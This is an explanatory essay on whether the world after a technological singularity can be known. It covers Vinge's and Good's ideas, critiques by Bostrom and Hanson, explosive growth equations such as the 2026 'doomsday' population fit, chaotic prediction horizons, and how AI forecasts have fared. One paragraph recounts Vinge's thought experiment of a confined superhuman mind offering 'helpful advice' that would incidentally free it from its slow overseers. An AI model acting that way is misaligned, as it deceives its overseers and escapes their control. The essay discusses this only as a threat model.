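# Can anything be known about the world after a technological singularity?

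## What does it mean to say that nothing can be known beyond a singularity?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which minds smarter than humans begin to drive technological progress. These minds might be computers, networks of computers, or people with artificially enhanced intelligence. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the term in the 1980s and 1990s. He also held that people living before that point cannot foresee what comes after it, and perhaps could not understand it either.

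If Vinge was right, today's forecasts, scenarios and plans that extend past the arrival of superhuman minds would be worthless, however carefully they were made. But the claim has to be made more precise before anyone can test it. Vinge put it in several ways over two decades, some much bolder than others, and other writers have used "singularity" for things that have little to do with knowledge.

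### From von Neumann to Vinge

The earliest use of the word "singularity" that Vinge knew of goes back to the mathematician and computer pioneer John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, a memorial article of 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". The remark is about the pace of change. It doesn't refer to thinking machines, and it leaves open whether anyone could foresee what would follow.

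Vinge (1993) quoted the remark in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, and noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he thought, people would get more technical riches than they could absorb.

The British statistician I. J. Good had already supplied the missing part in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good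 also said nothing about the limits of knowledge. With that condition, he even assumed that people could still ask the machine for advice and use the answer.

Vinge came to the idea through a story he could not sell. In "Bookworm, Run!", which the magazine *Analog* published in 1966, a chimpanzee linked to a computer gains human-level intelligence. Vinge never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first human to get the same treatment. When he once attempted a story of that kind, the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In a later note, available in the online entry *Vinge law*, Vinge described how extrapolating technology (extending a trend beyond the observed range) had dropped him "over an abyss". When people create intelligences greater than their own, he wrote, history will reach "a place where extrapolation breaks down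 and new models must be applied", after which people will no longer understand the world. Mark Twain could have predicted television, but a dog never could. The practical lesson for writers was to keep their supermen offstage or write about them as children.

He first used "singularity" in this sense on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference in 1982, as he told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in a 2003 interview. His own list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, gives a January 1983 column in *Omni* magazine as his first attempt at the subject in print. The American writer Stewart Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, traced the image to black holes and quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking's statement that at the singularity inside one "our ability to predict the future would break down". Brand also quoted the version in Vinge's fiction, which follows the sentence about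 new models with another saying that those models "are beyond our intelligence". The addition matters because scientists often replace failed models with new ones they can understand, as physicists did when they began to study the atom, whereas no human would be able to grasp these.

In his 1993 paper, Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", networks that do the same, interfaces so close that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Based largely on the trend in computer hardware, he wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Animals adapt to problems, he argued, but often no faster than natural selection allows, and natural selection has to test each change in the world itself. Humans can test changes in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands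 of times faster. Vinge argued that minds running such tests much faster still would open a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He called this "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

The paper's most famous phrase, "an opaque wall across the future", describes a feeling among writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to keep to what technology might really do. They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but now their extrapolations reached it in the near future. Later writers nevertheless quote the phrase as Vinge's thesis.

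Vinge himself speculated about the world after the singularity. He distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running faster, from strong superhumanity, which differs from human minds in kind, and he believed that thinking about the strong sort would produce the best guesses about the later world. He asked what becomes of a self when pieces of it can be copied and merged. He suggested that our ideas of good and evil assume separate, unchanging minds that communicate through narrow channels, and that the new era would be too different to fit them. He also discussed human extinction and human-level minds that serve as components of larger ones. But he wrote that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a month or two after the event.

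### Several claims under one word

By 2007 the word "singularity" had so many meanings that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, sorted its users into three schools. In an essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a research organisation that supports his work, he gave each school a core claim and a bolder one.

| School, with advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
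|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change (Ray Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so one can date new technologies with fair precision |
| Event Horizon (Vinge) | Minds that improve on the human one will make a future different in kind from the past | Only a mind at least as smart could know what a superhuman mind would do, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable |
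| Intelligence Explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges upward until it meets physical limits |

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another, while the strong ones tend to conflict. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The strong Event Horizon claim allows no such description. The strong Intelligence Explosion claim also rules it out, because progress would no longer follow Moore's law by then. So a person can expect a singularity in Kurzweil's sense and reject Vinge's claim that the future beyond it is unknowable, and anyone who holds the strong form of Kurzweil's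 position must reject that claim.

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea, along with Vinge's replies, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. One commenter, the Australian writer Damien Broderick, passed on a division of the idea into three by Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher on future technology. The Transcension is a change of humans into something completely different and unknowable. The Inflexion Point is the moment when the S-shaped curve of progress stops steepening and starts to level off. The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which we can't predict or understand much of what happens, because it gets too weird.

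A prediction horizon depends partly on the forecaster, unlike an inflexion point, which is a feature of a curve that somebody might forecast years ahead. Broderick warned against confusing the horizon with the Transcension, since a world can be too strange for us to foresee even if nobody has rewritten the laws of physics. Vinge accepted this limit on prediction as part of what he had meant, but denied that anything need become infinite. In a talk some years later, Vinge (2005) explained the mathematical analogy as a place where a function loses "some regularity property". He therefore differs from those who base the limit on growth equations that run to infinity.

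Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher and another of Hanson's commentators, distinguished three ideas: Verticality, technological progress so fast that its curve looks vertical; Superintelligence, the creation of minds that far surpass the best human ones; and Unpredictability, the claim that we cannot know what the world will be like afterwards. Bostrom observed that Vinge seemed to believe all three but did not make clear which belonged to the definition of a singularity. If superintelligence arrived and progress went vertical, but Unpredictability turned out to be false, we could say either that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called the question purely verbal, but worth settling so that people stop talking past each other.

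The case he imagined is at least coherent. A superintelligence whose makers gave it a goal they understood, and whose technology let it achieve that goal, could remake the world very quickly in a direction someone had stated beforehand. Neither speed nor great intelligence rules out such knowledge of a superintelligence's goals by definition, though whether anyone will ever have it is a separate question.

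Other combinations are possible. Bostrom expected nanotechnology, the manufacture of objects molecule by molecule, to progress very fast even without superintelligence. Alexander Chislenko, another commentator, thought that civilisation had already become unpredictable for most people, even without a superhuman mind. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) cites the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts both acceleration and superintelligence but rejects the discontinuity. On a cosmic scale, he sees no reason to rank this step above earlier rises in complexity.

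Bostrom was "not at all sure that Unpredictability would hold", and he regretted that some people had made it a defining feature of the singularity, which he thought created a mental block. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, presents Bostrom's doubt alongside Vinge's wall. The website Nanotechnology Now defined the singularity in the way Bostrom regretted, as the stage at which "we can no longer predict the ramifications" of technology. This makes it true by definition that nobody can predict what follows a singularity, but it is no evidence that the arrival of superintelligence would be a singularity in that sense.

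Academic usage has since tied the singularity less closely to unpredictability, though the connection remains. *Against the singularity hypothesis* describes the singularity in terms of a quantity, accelerated growth in that quantity, and a resulting discontinuity in human history. Prediction is not one of the components. Eden's discontinuity still includes a horizon beyond which we cannot foresee events. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an overview of the field, describes the development of AI after the singularity as "out of human control and hard to predict", which is a much weaker claim than that it is unknowable.

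### The strong claim and the mild claim

The strong unknowability claim is that nothing useful can be known in advance about the world after a singularity. The mild unknowability claim is that progress after a singularity would be qualitatively harder to understand than past progress, but not completely unknowable.

Vinge has made both the strong claim and the weaker one. He told Kelly (1995), in the *Wired* interview *Singular Visionary*, that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". In *Singularity*, a message that Hanson forwarded to a mailing list, Vinge (1998) reduced his position to two statements, that superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He added that he liked to speculate about the post-human world, usually after admitting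 that he had no business doing so.

In Vinge's experience, critics had mostly doubted that anyone could build human-level machine minds, but Hanson's commentators more often objected to unknowability. Vinge replied that the mild claim was still very credible and that his intuition still supported the strong one. But he conceded that he had no killer argument against Hanson's view that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way. He also said that over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed picture of superhuman minds increasingly plausible. His position kept shifting. In 2003 he told Blaschke that the later world is "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity", and in a talk two years later he described it as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before".

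The mild and strong claims have very different practical consequences. Someone who accepts the mild claim can still plan, with wide margins for error. Bostrom argued that someone convinced of the strong claim would have no reason to work for a good singularity rather than a bad one, since nobody could tell what present actions would lead to.

The strong claim needs the word "useful", since without it a single trivial truth about the world after a singularity would refute it. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* offers a borderline case. We can expect superintelligent beings to have ideas we cannot now conceive, and so expect profound change, without being able to say what the change will be. That might be enough to justify preparing early, but it would not help anyone choose between two ways of preparing.

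What can be known also depends on who is trying to know it. Chislenko preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because a horizon implies an observer and moves when the observer does. The strong claim has to hold for people making decisions at the time of the singularity, with whatever they have learned by then, as well as for people in 1993.

Defenders of the claim that nothing can be known beyond a singularity give different arguments for it. Some appeal to growth equations, some argue that nobody could predict a chess computer's next move without playing as well as it does, and some draw an analogy in which humans are to superhumans as goldfish are to humans. Refuting one of these arguments would not refute the others.

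### What the different kinds of reasoning need

The claim that nothing useful can be known about the world after a singularity means that every method of learning about it fails. These methods rely on different assumptions about the future.

Extrapolation works only if whatever produced a trend keeps producing it. Vinge extrapolated when he used the growth of computer hardware to date the singularity. Infinitely many curves fit any given set of data points and diverge beyond them, and *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* notes that there is no canonical way to choose the best one. In practice, people choose a simple curve and assume that the causes will stay the same. Chislenko recalled calculating with his son how soon the boy would be the size of a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. The arithmetic was presumably correct, but the boy would not keep growing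 at that rate. Extrapolating past a singularity doesn't require a detailed picture of the world after it, but it does require that the old causes still operate there.

Prediction from a model starts with causes. An astronomer can predict an eclipse from the laws of motion and the present positions of the sun, moon and earth, without having seen an eclipse before. This kind of prediction can still work when a trend ends. For example, someone with a rough model of how children grow can predict that they will stop growing. It requires laws that still hold at the later date and a description of the conditions to which they apply. For a world with superintelligence, the laws might come from physics, economics or a theory of how agents pursue goals, and any of these could fail while the others held.

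In 1993 Vinge used a thought experiment against the nanotechnology engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. If you were locked in your house with limited data access to the outside, Vinge wrote, and your masters thought a million times more slowly than you, then over some years of your own time you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

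For the argument to work, the imagined house must match the real case in the relevant respect, here the difference in speed, and the reader must judge the imagined case soundly. The reader doesn't have to believe that such a house will exist. Vinge's other case, a dog's mind running at very high speed, is about the kind of mind instead. He assumed the speed and asked whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight.

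Backward induction is a method for choosing. One works out the best choice at the last stage, uses its value to judge the stage before, and steps back in this way to the present. Say a walker can take a valley path, which costs her nothing and ends at a village worth 6 to her, or a ridge path, which costs 1 in effort. From the ridge she can go on to a mountain hut worth 8 or a campsite worth 3. She would choose the hut, so standing on the ridge is worth 8, and taking the ridge path is worth 8 − 1 = 7. That beats 6, and she should go up. In general, the value *V* of being in a state *s* is

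*V*(*s*) = max { *r*(*s*, *a*) + *V*(*s*′) },

where the maximum runs over the available moves *a*, *r* is the immediate gain or cost of a move, and *s*′ is the state it leads to.

The calculation has to start from a terminal value, which is the value the chooser assigns to the final state. It also needs a list of the moves open at each stage and some idea of where each one leads. If the walker cannot put any value on the hut, she cannot work out what the ridge is worth to her. But she can choose the ridge as long as she knows the hut's value is above 7, even if she doesn't know its exact value or what the hut looks like.

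## Does a growth curve that runs to infinity mark the limit of prediction?

Some people expect a singularity because of growth curves. They fit an equation to past population or economic output, extend it, and find a date at which the quantity becomes infinite. The equation gives no sensible values after that date, but this doesn't by itself show that nobody can know anything about the world after it.

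### How an equation reaches infinity

Something that grows by a fixed percentage each year grows exponentially. It can become enormous, but on any date you name its size is still finite. This changes if the percentage itself goes up as the thing gets bigger. Suppose the growth rate is proportional to size, so that a population twice as large also grows at twice the percentage rate. With *x* for the size, *t* for time in years and *a* for a constant, the equation is

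d*x*/d*t* = *a* · *x*².

To solve it, collect the *x* terms on one side, which gives d*x*/*x*² = *a* · d*t*, and integrate. The result is −1/*x* = *a* · *t* + *C*. If *x* starts at *x*₀ when *t* = 0, then *C* = −1/*x*₀, and rearranging gives

*x* = 1/(*a*(*T* − *t*)), where *T* = 1/(*a* · *x*₀).

If *a* = 0.01 and the starting size is 1, then *T* is 100, and *x* reaches 2 at year 50, 4 at year 75 and 8 at year 87.5. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into a century. The formula divides by zero at year 100 and gives *x* = −100 at year 101.

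A population of minus 100 is meaningless, and nothing in the equation connects the negative values to the positive ones before the gap. If the equation described a real population, it must have stopped doing so before year 100. The population could then crash, level off or keep growing at a slower rate, and each of these is compatible with the equation having held until then.

Removing the infinity takes very little. Suppose that there is some maximum size *K*, and add a factor that shrinks as *x* approaches it:

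d*x*/d*t* = *a* · *x*² · (1 − *x*/*K*).

While *x* is small, the new factor is close to 1 and has little effect. Near *K* it falls towards zero, growth stops, and *x* never gets past *K*. With *K* = 1,000 in the example above, *x* is about 185 at year 100, when the first equation gives infinity. *x* passes 500 half a year later and reaches 990 at about year 101.

Gregory Benford, an American physicist and science fiction writer, raised this objection in the comments on Vinge that Hanson collected in 1998. He wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", and that there are always such terms. The objection doesn't refute Vinge's argument, which depends on the arrival of smarter minds rather than on anything becoming infinite. Vinge told another commentator that the suggestion of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of the word "singularity".

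The resistive term limits growth, but someone living in year 90 could not tell from the record whether the limit was a thousand or a million, and so could not tell how far the curve would climb before it began to flatten. In that year, *x* is 10 and the growth rates in the two equations differ by only 1 percent, much less than the noise in real data.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

The best-known equation of this kind dates from 1960. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published it in *Science* under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Models of animal populations usually assumed that crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food. The three authors suggested that people, who can communicate, behave more like a single coalition playing against nature, so that a larger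 population might grow faster. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and obtained

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / *τ*⁰·⁹⁹,

where *N* is the number of people and *τ* is the number of years left before 2026.87. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost the equation solved above. The typical error was about 7 percent, and the date had a margin of five and a half years either way.

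The paper gives the growth constant, *a* in the underlying equation, as 5.5 × 10⁻¹², which doesn't fit the other published constants. That value is right only if the exponent is exactly 1. With an exponent of 0.99, *a* is about 4.3 × 10⁻¹². The forecast doesn't depend on *a*.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, observed that the choice of Friday the 13th suggests the authors were joking. They also wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve, because they would be squeezed to death first. But the curve was a serious fit, and we can now compare it with actual population growth. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, give the dates at which population passed each billion up to 1999.

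| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.8 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | about 8.3 |

The forecast predicted population well for more than thirty years, and if anything it was too low. Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, noted that population was still above the forecast in 1994, halfway to doomsday. *End of the world in 2026?* dates the divergence between the forecast and the actual population to around 2000.

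The formula had begun to fail much earlier. According to Roodman, the growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. By 1994 the formula required growth of about 3 percent a year, roughly double the real rate, yet the total population still matched it. Anyone who checked only the total would have missed that the theory's mechanism had failed a quarter of a century before.

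"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" supports its forecast by showing how the prediction would have improved over time. It calculates that, with the evidence of his own day, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But these errors are measured from the date the paper itself fitted, so they show only that the curve described the past consistently. Run backwards, the same curve has a single human being alive some 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. The paper explains this by saying that its assumption about communication must fail for early humans, but it expresses no similar doubt about the curve's future end.

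The data also did not fix the date. *End of the world in 2026?* found that moving doomsday to about 2100 and raising the exponent to 1.17 also gives a reasonable fit. *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* adds a limiting term and gets a curve that also looks right but has no doomsday.

*Against the singularity hypothesis* uses the episode as a warning that fast growth often slows. The warning is fair, but population growth had a particular reason to slow, because in most of the world women began to have fewer children as living standards rose. Later forecasters turned to economic output, which has no equally obvious reason to slow.

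### What the forecasters placed beyond the date

Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted similar curves to population, world output and stock market indices. A plain curve for population reached infinity in 2078. When they added oscillations that speed up as the date approaches, the date moved to 2056. After refitting with some data points removed, they settled on 2052, give or take ten years.

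They did not expect an infinite population. Singularities, they wrote, "are not present in reality but foreshadow an important transition". Their example is a coin spinning on a table. In the idealised equations, it turns faster and faster as it settles, making infinitely many turns in a finite time. In reality, air and friction take over near the end and the coin stops. It is easy to predict that the coin will lie flat after the singularity, but that prediction relies on things the idealised equations leave out.

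Johansen and Sornette sketched several possible outcomes for humanity, including a severe recession on a damaged Earth, a society in balance with nature that values knowledge above material wealth, and the settlement of other planets, with renewed acceleration and another singularity centuries later. Nothing in their equation makes any of these more likely than the others. They also counted the slowdown in population growth since 1970 as a sign that the transition had begun, because friction smooths out singularities in real systems. That may be so, but if acceleration and slowdown both count as support, it is hard to see what would count against the theory. Their curve for the Dow Jones share index, which was easier to test, put the index between 36,000 and 40,000 in 2018–2020, but it finished 2020 at about 30,600.

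David Roodman's study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy used estimates of gross world product (the total value of what the world produces in a year) from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He added randomness to the growth equation, so each run of the model produces a different history. In one run output explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it has not exploded by 5000 CE. When the runs start from the actual figure for 2019, the median year of explosion is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way, and the chance that output never explodes is 1 in 10⁶⁹.

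That last figure holds only if the model is right, and Roodman had reasons to doubt it. When he fitted the model to data up to 1700 and ran it forward, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations, so the industrial revolution was more than random variation around the model's curve. Growth since 1990 has also been slower than the model predicts. He concluded that the infinity shows where the model loses accuracy, because some once negligible factor starts to matter.

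To see what such a factor might do, he added natural resources to a version of the model without randomness. Sunlight replenishes them and economic activity uses them up. Output still took off, but resources then plunged, causing output to fall too. So a model can reproduce the long acceleration of the past and still end in collapse.

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2026) again found that explosion was "all but inevitable" under his model, with the same median year. He takes this as evidence that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. This is a modest claim about what happens after that year, since it gives planners a reason to prepare for both a boom and a crash but no way to know which will come.

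### Walls and horizons

Writers on the technological singularity often say that we cannot see beyond it, just as we cannot see beyond the event horizon of a black hole. In Backreaction's *What is a singularity?* (2014), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder complained that this confuses the singularity with the event horizon, the boundary from inside which nothing can escape. The singularity lies further in, where general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, gives an infinite curvature of space and time.

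The equations physicists use to make predictions still work at a black hole's event horizon. If the black hole is large enough, a traveller who falls through the horizon notices nothing special. Physicists who stay outside can calculate what will happen to her, but they can't receive any signal that would confirm it. What the horizon hides therefore depends on where the observer is. Being unable to observe something is also less of a handicap than it sounds, since people forecast future events before they can observe them.

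The equations do fail at the singularity itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* explains that the most widely accepted definition of a singularity is based on paths that stop short, so that a particle following one would "run out of world" after a finite time. Many eminent physicists take this as a sign that general relativity is breaking down, and Backreaction reports that quantum effects are widely believed to remove the singularity altogether. If growth curves resemble black holes in this respect, the natural response to an infinity is to look for a better theory of growth.

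Chaotic systems show what a real limit on prediction is like. They obey fixed laws, but small errors in measuring their present state grow exponentially. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives the standard formula. Say the initial error is *ε* and grows as *ε* · e^(*λt*), where *λ* measures how quickly errors multiply. If the forecaster can tolerate an error of at most *δ*, forecasts become useless after a time

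*T* = (1/*λ*) · ln(*δ*/*ε*),

leaving out a constant that depends on the system. Suppose that *λ* is 0.5 per day and the initial error is a hundredth of what the forecaster can tolerate. Then *T* is 2 × ln 100, or about 9.2 days. Measuring ten times more accurately adds 4.6 days, and another tenfold improvement adds only another 4.6.

This horizon has no fixed date. Forecasts get worse gradually, better measurements extend the limit but each extension is much harder than the last, and a forecaster who measures again tomorrow can forecast a day further ahead. The horizon also applies only to some questions. No one can forecast the weather in Toronto on 20 July next year, but it will probably be warmer than on 20 January.

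Forecasts from a growth equation also become unreliable before the equation fails. In the example with *T* = 100, reducing the starting size by 1 percent cuts the value at year 99 from 100 to 50.

Nobody has measured a *λ* for human history, so historians and economists can't use the formula to calculate how far ahead they can predict. Ganguly also argues that no computable reasoner could calculate its own maximum prediction horizon for every chaotic environment. The proof is only a sketch, and even if it holds, people could still estimate the horizon in particular cases, as weather forecasters do.

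### Extrapolating across a break

A break in a trend need not stop extrapolation if there are earlier breaks to compare it with. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) divided economic history into periods of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the last. He used estimates of world output going back two million years and, for comparison, the growth of the largest animal brains before that.

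| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | |
| Hunting and gathering | 224,000 years | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140-fold |

If there is another transition and it brings a similar speed-up, dividing 6.3 years (329 weeks) by the three speed-ups gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but admitted that it was hard to see in much detail how an economy could grow like that.

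The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years. Hanson put the doubling time in 2000 at about 15 years and explained the difference by a long, slow transition from farming to industry, which his model showed reaching its midpoint in 2020. By his fitted constants, output should have been doubling about every 13 years around 2010. In Roodman's figures, which come from a different series, output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

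Hanson also tested his method by refitting it to data that stopped in 1900. His preferred model then predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the next century, but it actually grew 37-fold. The model gave almost the same industrial doubling time as it did with the full data, 6.4 years, but put the transition in 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that estimates of timing are less reliable than estimates of growth rates. However, industry was already well established by 1900, so this did not test whether anyone could foresee a new mode from inside an old one. A rough substitute for that test is to apply the first two speed-ups in the table to farming. They give a doubling time of 4 to 6 years for the next mode, which is close to the fitted 6.3. This result is less impressive because Hanson chose the modes after seeing the whole series.

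The obvious objection is that the sample is small. In the online discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Roodman remarked that Hanson extrapolates from past explosions, "the few that we know of". There have been two economic transitions, or three if we count the growth of animal brains, which Hanson said was not directly comparable with growth in output. Two or three cases can't show how much such speed-ups vary. Roodman added that if you apply the method again, the mode after next could arrive within days and double in seconds, which brings back the infinity that the separate modes had seemed to avoid. Hanson expected growth to run into physical limits within a few decades at most.

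Hanson has been more cautious about the result than some accounts suggest. In a reworded abstract of the paper, he finds only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. In 2008 a magazine printed his article on the subject with an opening that said he expected such a change. He wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that this was too bold and that his draft had used "may". In the article, which Econlib (2008) quotes, he predicts that growth would speed up 60- to 250-fold if the pattern repeats, so that an economy doubling every 15 years would double in a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. Dividing the 6.3-year doubling time in his model, which the world economy has yet to reach, gives roughly the shorter times.

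Unlike ordinary extrapolation, Hanson's method can still work when the causes of growth change, as long as the transitions resemble one another, but it predicts only a growth rate.

### Why models of growth explode

Economists try to explain growth from its causes, so they can ask whether a new mode of growth is possible. Roodman illustrated the mechanism with an economy with four inputs: labour, capital, skills and technology. Doubling the first three doubles output, as if someone had built a second copy of the economy. Doubling technology as well doubles output again, because everyone can use the same idea at once.

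If output is the product of two inputs and each input starts at 1, output is also 1. Suppose investment then doubles both inputs, raising output to 4. With four times as much to invest, each input grows by 4 units, from 2 to 6, and output rises to 36. In the next round each input reaches 42 and output reaches 1,764. Growth gets faster every round, but every figure is finite. Infinity appears only when the mathematics replaces these rounds with infinitely many steps that take no time, whereas real inventions take time to spread.

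Robert Solow's standard model of steady growth, from the 1950s, avoids the explosion by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate no matter how rich a society becomes. So the model's steady growth also results partly from the modeller's assumptions.

Johansen and Sornette analyzed a model of this family in which the rate of invention is proportional to *A*^*θ* · *K*^*β*, where *A* is the stock of technology and *K* now stands for capital. With a constant population, output becomes infinite at a finite date if *θ* + *β* is greater than 1. The exponent *θ* is lower when each discovery makes the next one harder. *Against the singularity hypothesis* argues that this is normally the case, and cites a finding that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Roodman accepts that ideas may be getting harder to find, but replies that a growing economy can also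 spend more on looking for them. In the formula, a high *β* can make up for a low *θ*.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied models like these to artificial intelligence in a 2017 paper. They distinguished two kinds of explosion. In the first, the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite on every date. In the second, output becomes infinite at a finite date. If machines did all the research, so that doubling the machines doubled the rate of invention, *β* would be 1 and any *θ* above zero would produce the second kind.

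They also noted that a task the economy can't do without and can't speed up could prevent either kind. Suppose output depends on two tasks, done in amounts *x* and *y*, and equals 2/(1/*x* + 1/*y*). With one unit of each, output is 1. If machines make *x* infinite while people still supply one unit of *y*, output rises only to 2.

*Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, a report from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), defines explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year, which means a doubling in under three years. Output per head in the leading economies has grown at about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. The report nevertheless argues that models based on the production of ideas imply that sufficiently advanced AI could push growth above 30 percent. The outcome depends largely on whether some essential task stays slow, which a curve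 fitted to past output cannot show.

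## How have forecasts of AI fared as the predicted transition came closer?

Curves for population and output test forecasts of a singularity indirectly. Many people have also made dated forecasts about AI itself, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened. This comparison tests extrapolation towards a singularity, but it is less clear whether it shows anything about extrapolation past one.

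### Vinge's dates and symptoms

Early forecasts of machine intelligence gave dates that were much too early. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, like Simon a founder of the field, expected in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. The archive also lists Good's view that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive before 2000.

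In a 2012 paper, "How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To", Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts' predictions resembled both non-experts' predictions and older predictions that had already failed.

Vinge knew about this habit in 1993. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar dates, 2005 to 2030, to keep his own forecast from moving later as time passed. As of December 2026, four years of that window remain, and AI does not yet surpass the best people at nearly everything. The forecast is still open, but it has held up far better than Simon's or Minsky's.

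Vinge also listed symptoms people should see as the singularity approached. Automation would take over increasingly high-level jobs, and predictions of technological unemployment would finally come true. Radical ideas would also become commonplace faster. He thought the time this took had already fallen from decades to about eighteen months, though he admitted he might just be losing his imagination with age.

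The first symptom has appeared only in part. AI now does some very demanding intellectual work, including research mathematics. But in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd found no large effects on employment or GDP so far. By Todd's figures, people used AI to help with only 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025. The second symptom is too vague to check.

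Unlike Johansen and Sornette, Vinge described an outcome that would have counted against his theory. If no singularity was coming, he wrote, engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex design of hardware, and hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. The world would have very powerful computers that never "woke up", and what looked like a golden age would also be an end of progress. Computing power kept growing well past the early 2000s.

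### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd, who writes about AI, compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events), the public, AI experts, the heads of AI companies and himself. Almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The company heads were slightly too optimistic. When they promised something in six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

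The table gives some of the forecasts Todd discusses. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, here 80 percent.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
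|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
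| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Some of these errors are small. The forecasters were about eight months late on METR's measure, and Todd's own forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 looked on track in October. But a survey of more than a thousand researchers who had published at leading AI conferences was off by 28 years on mathematics.

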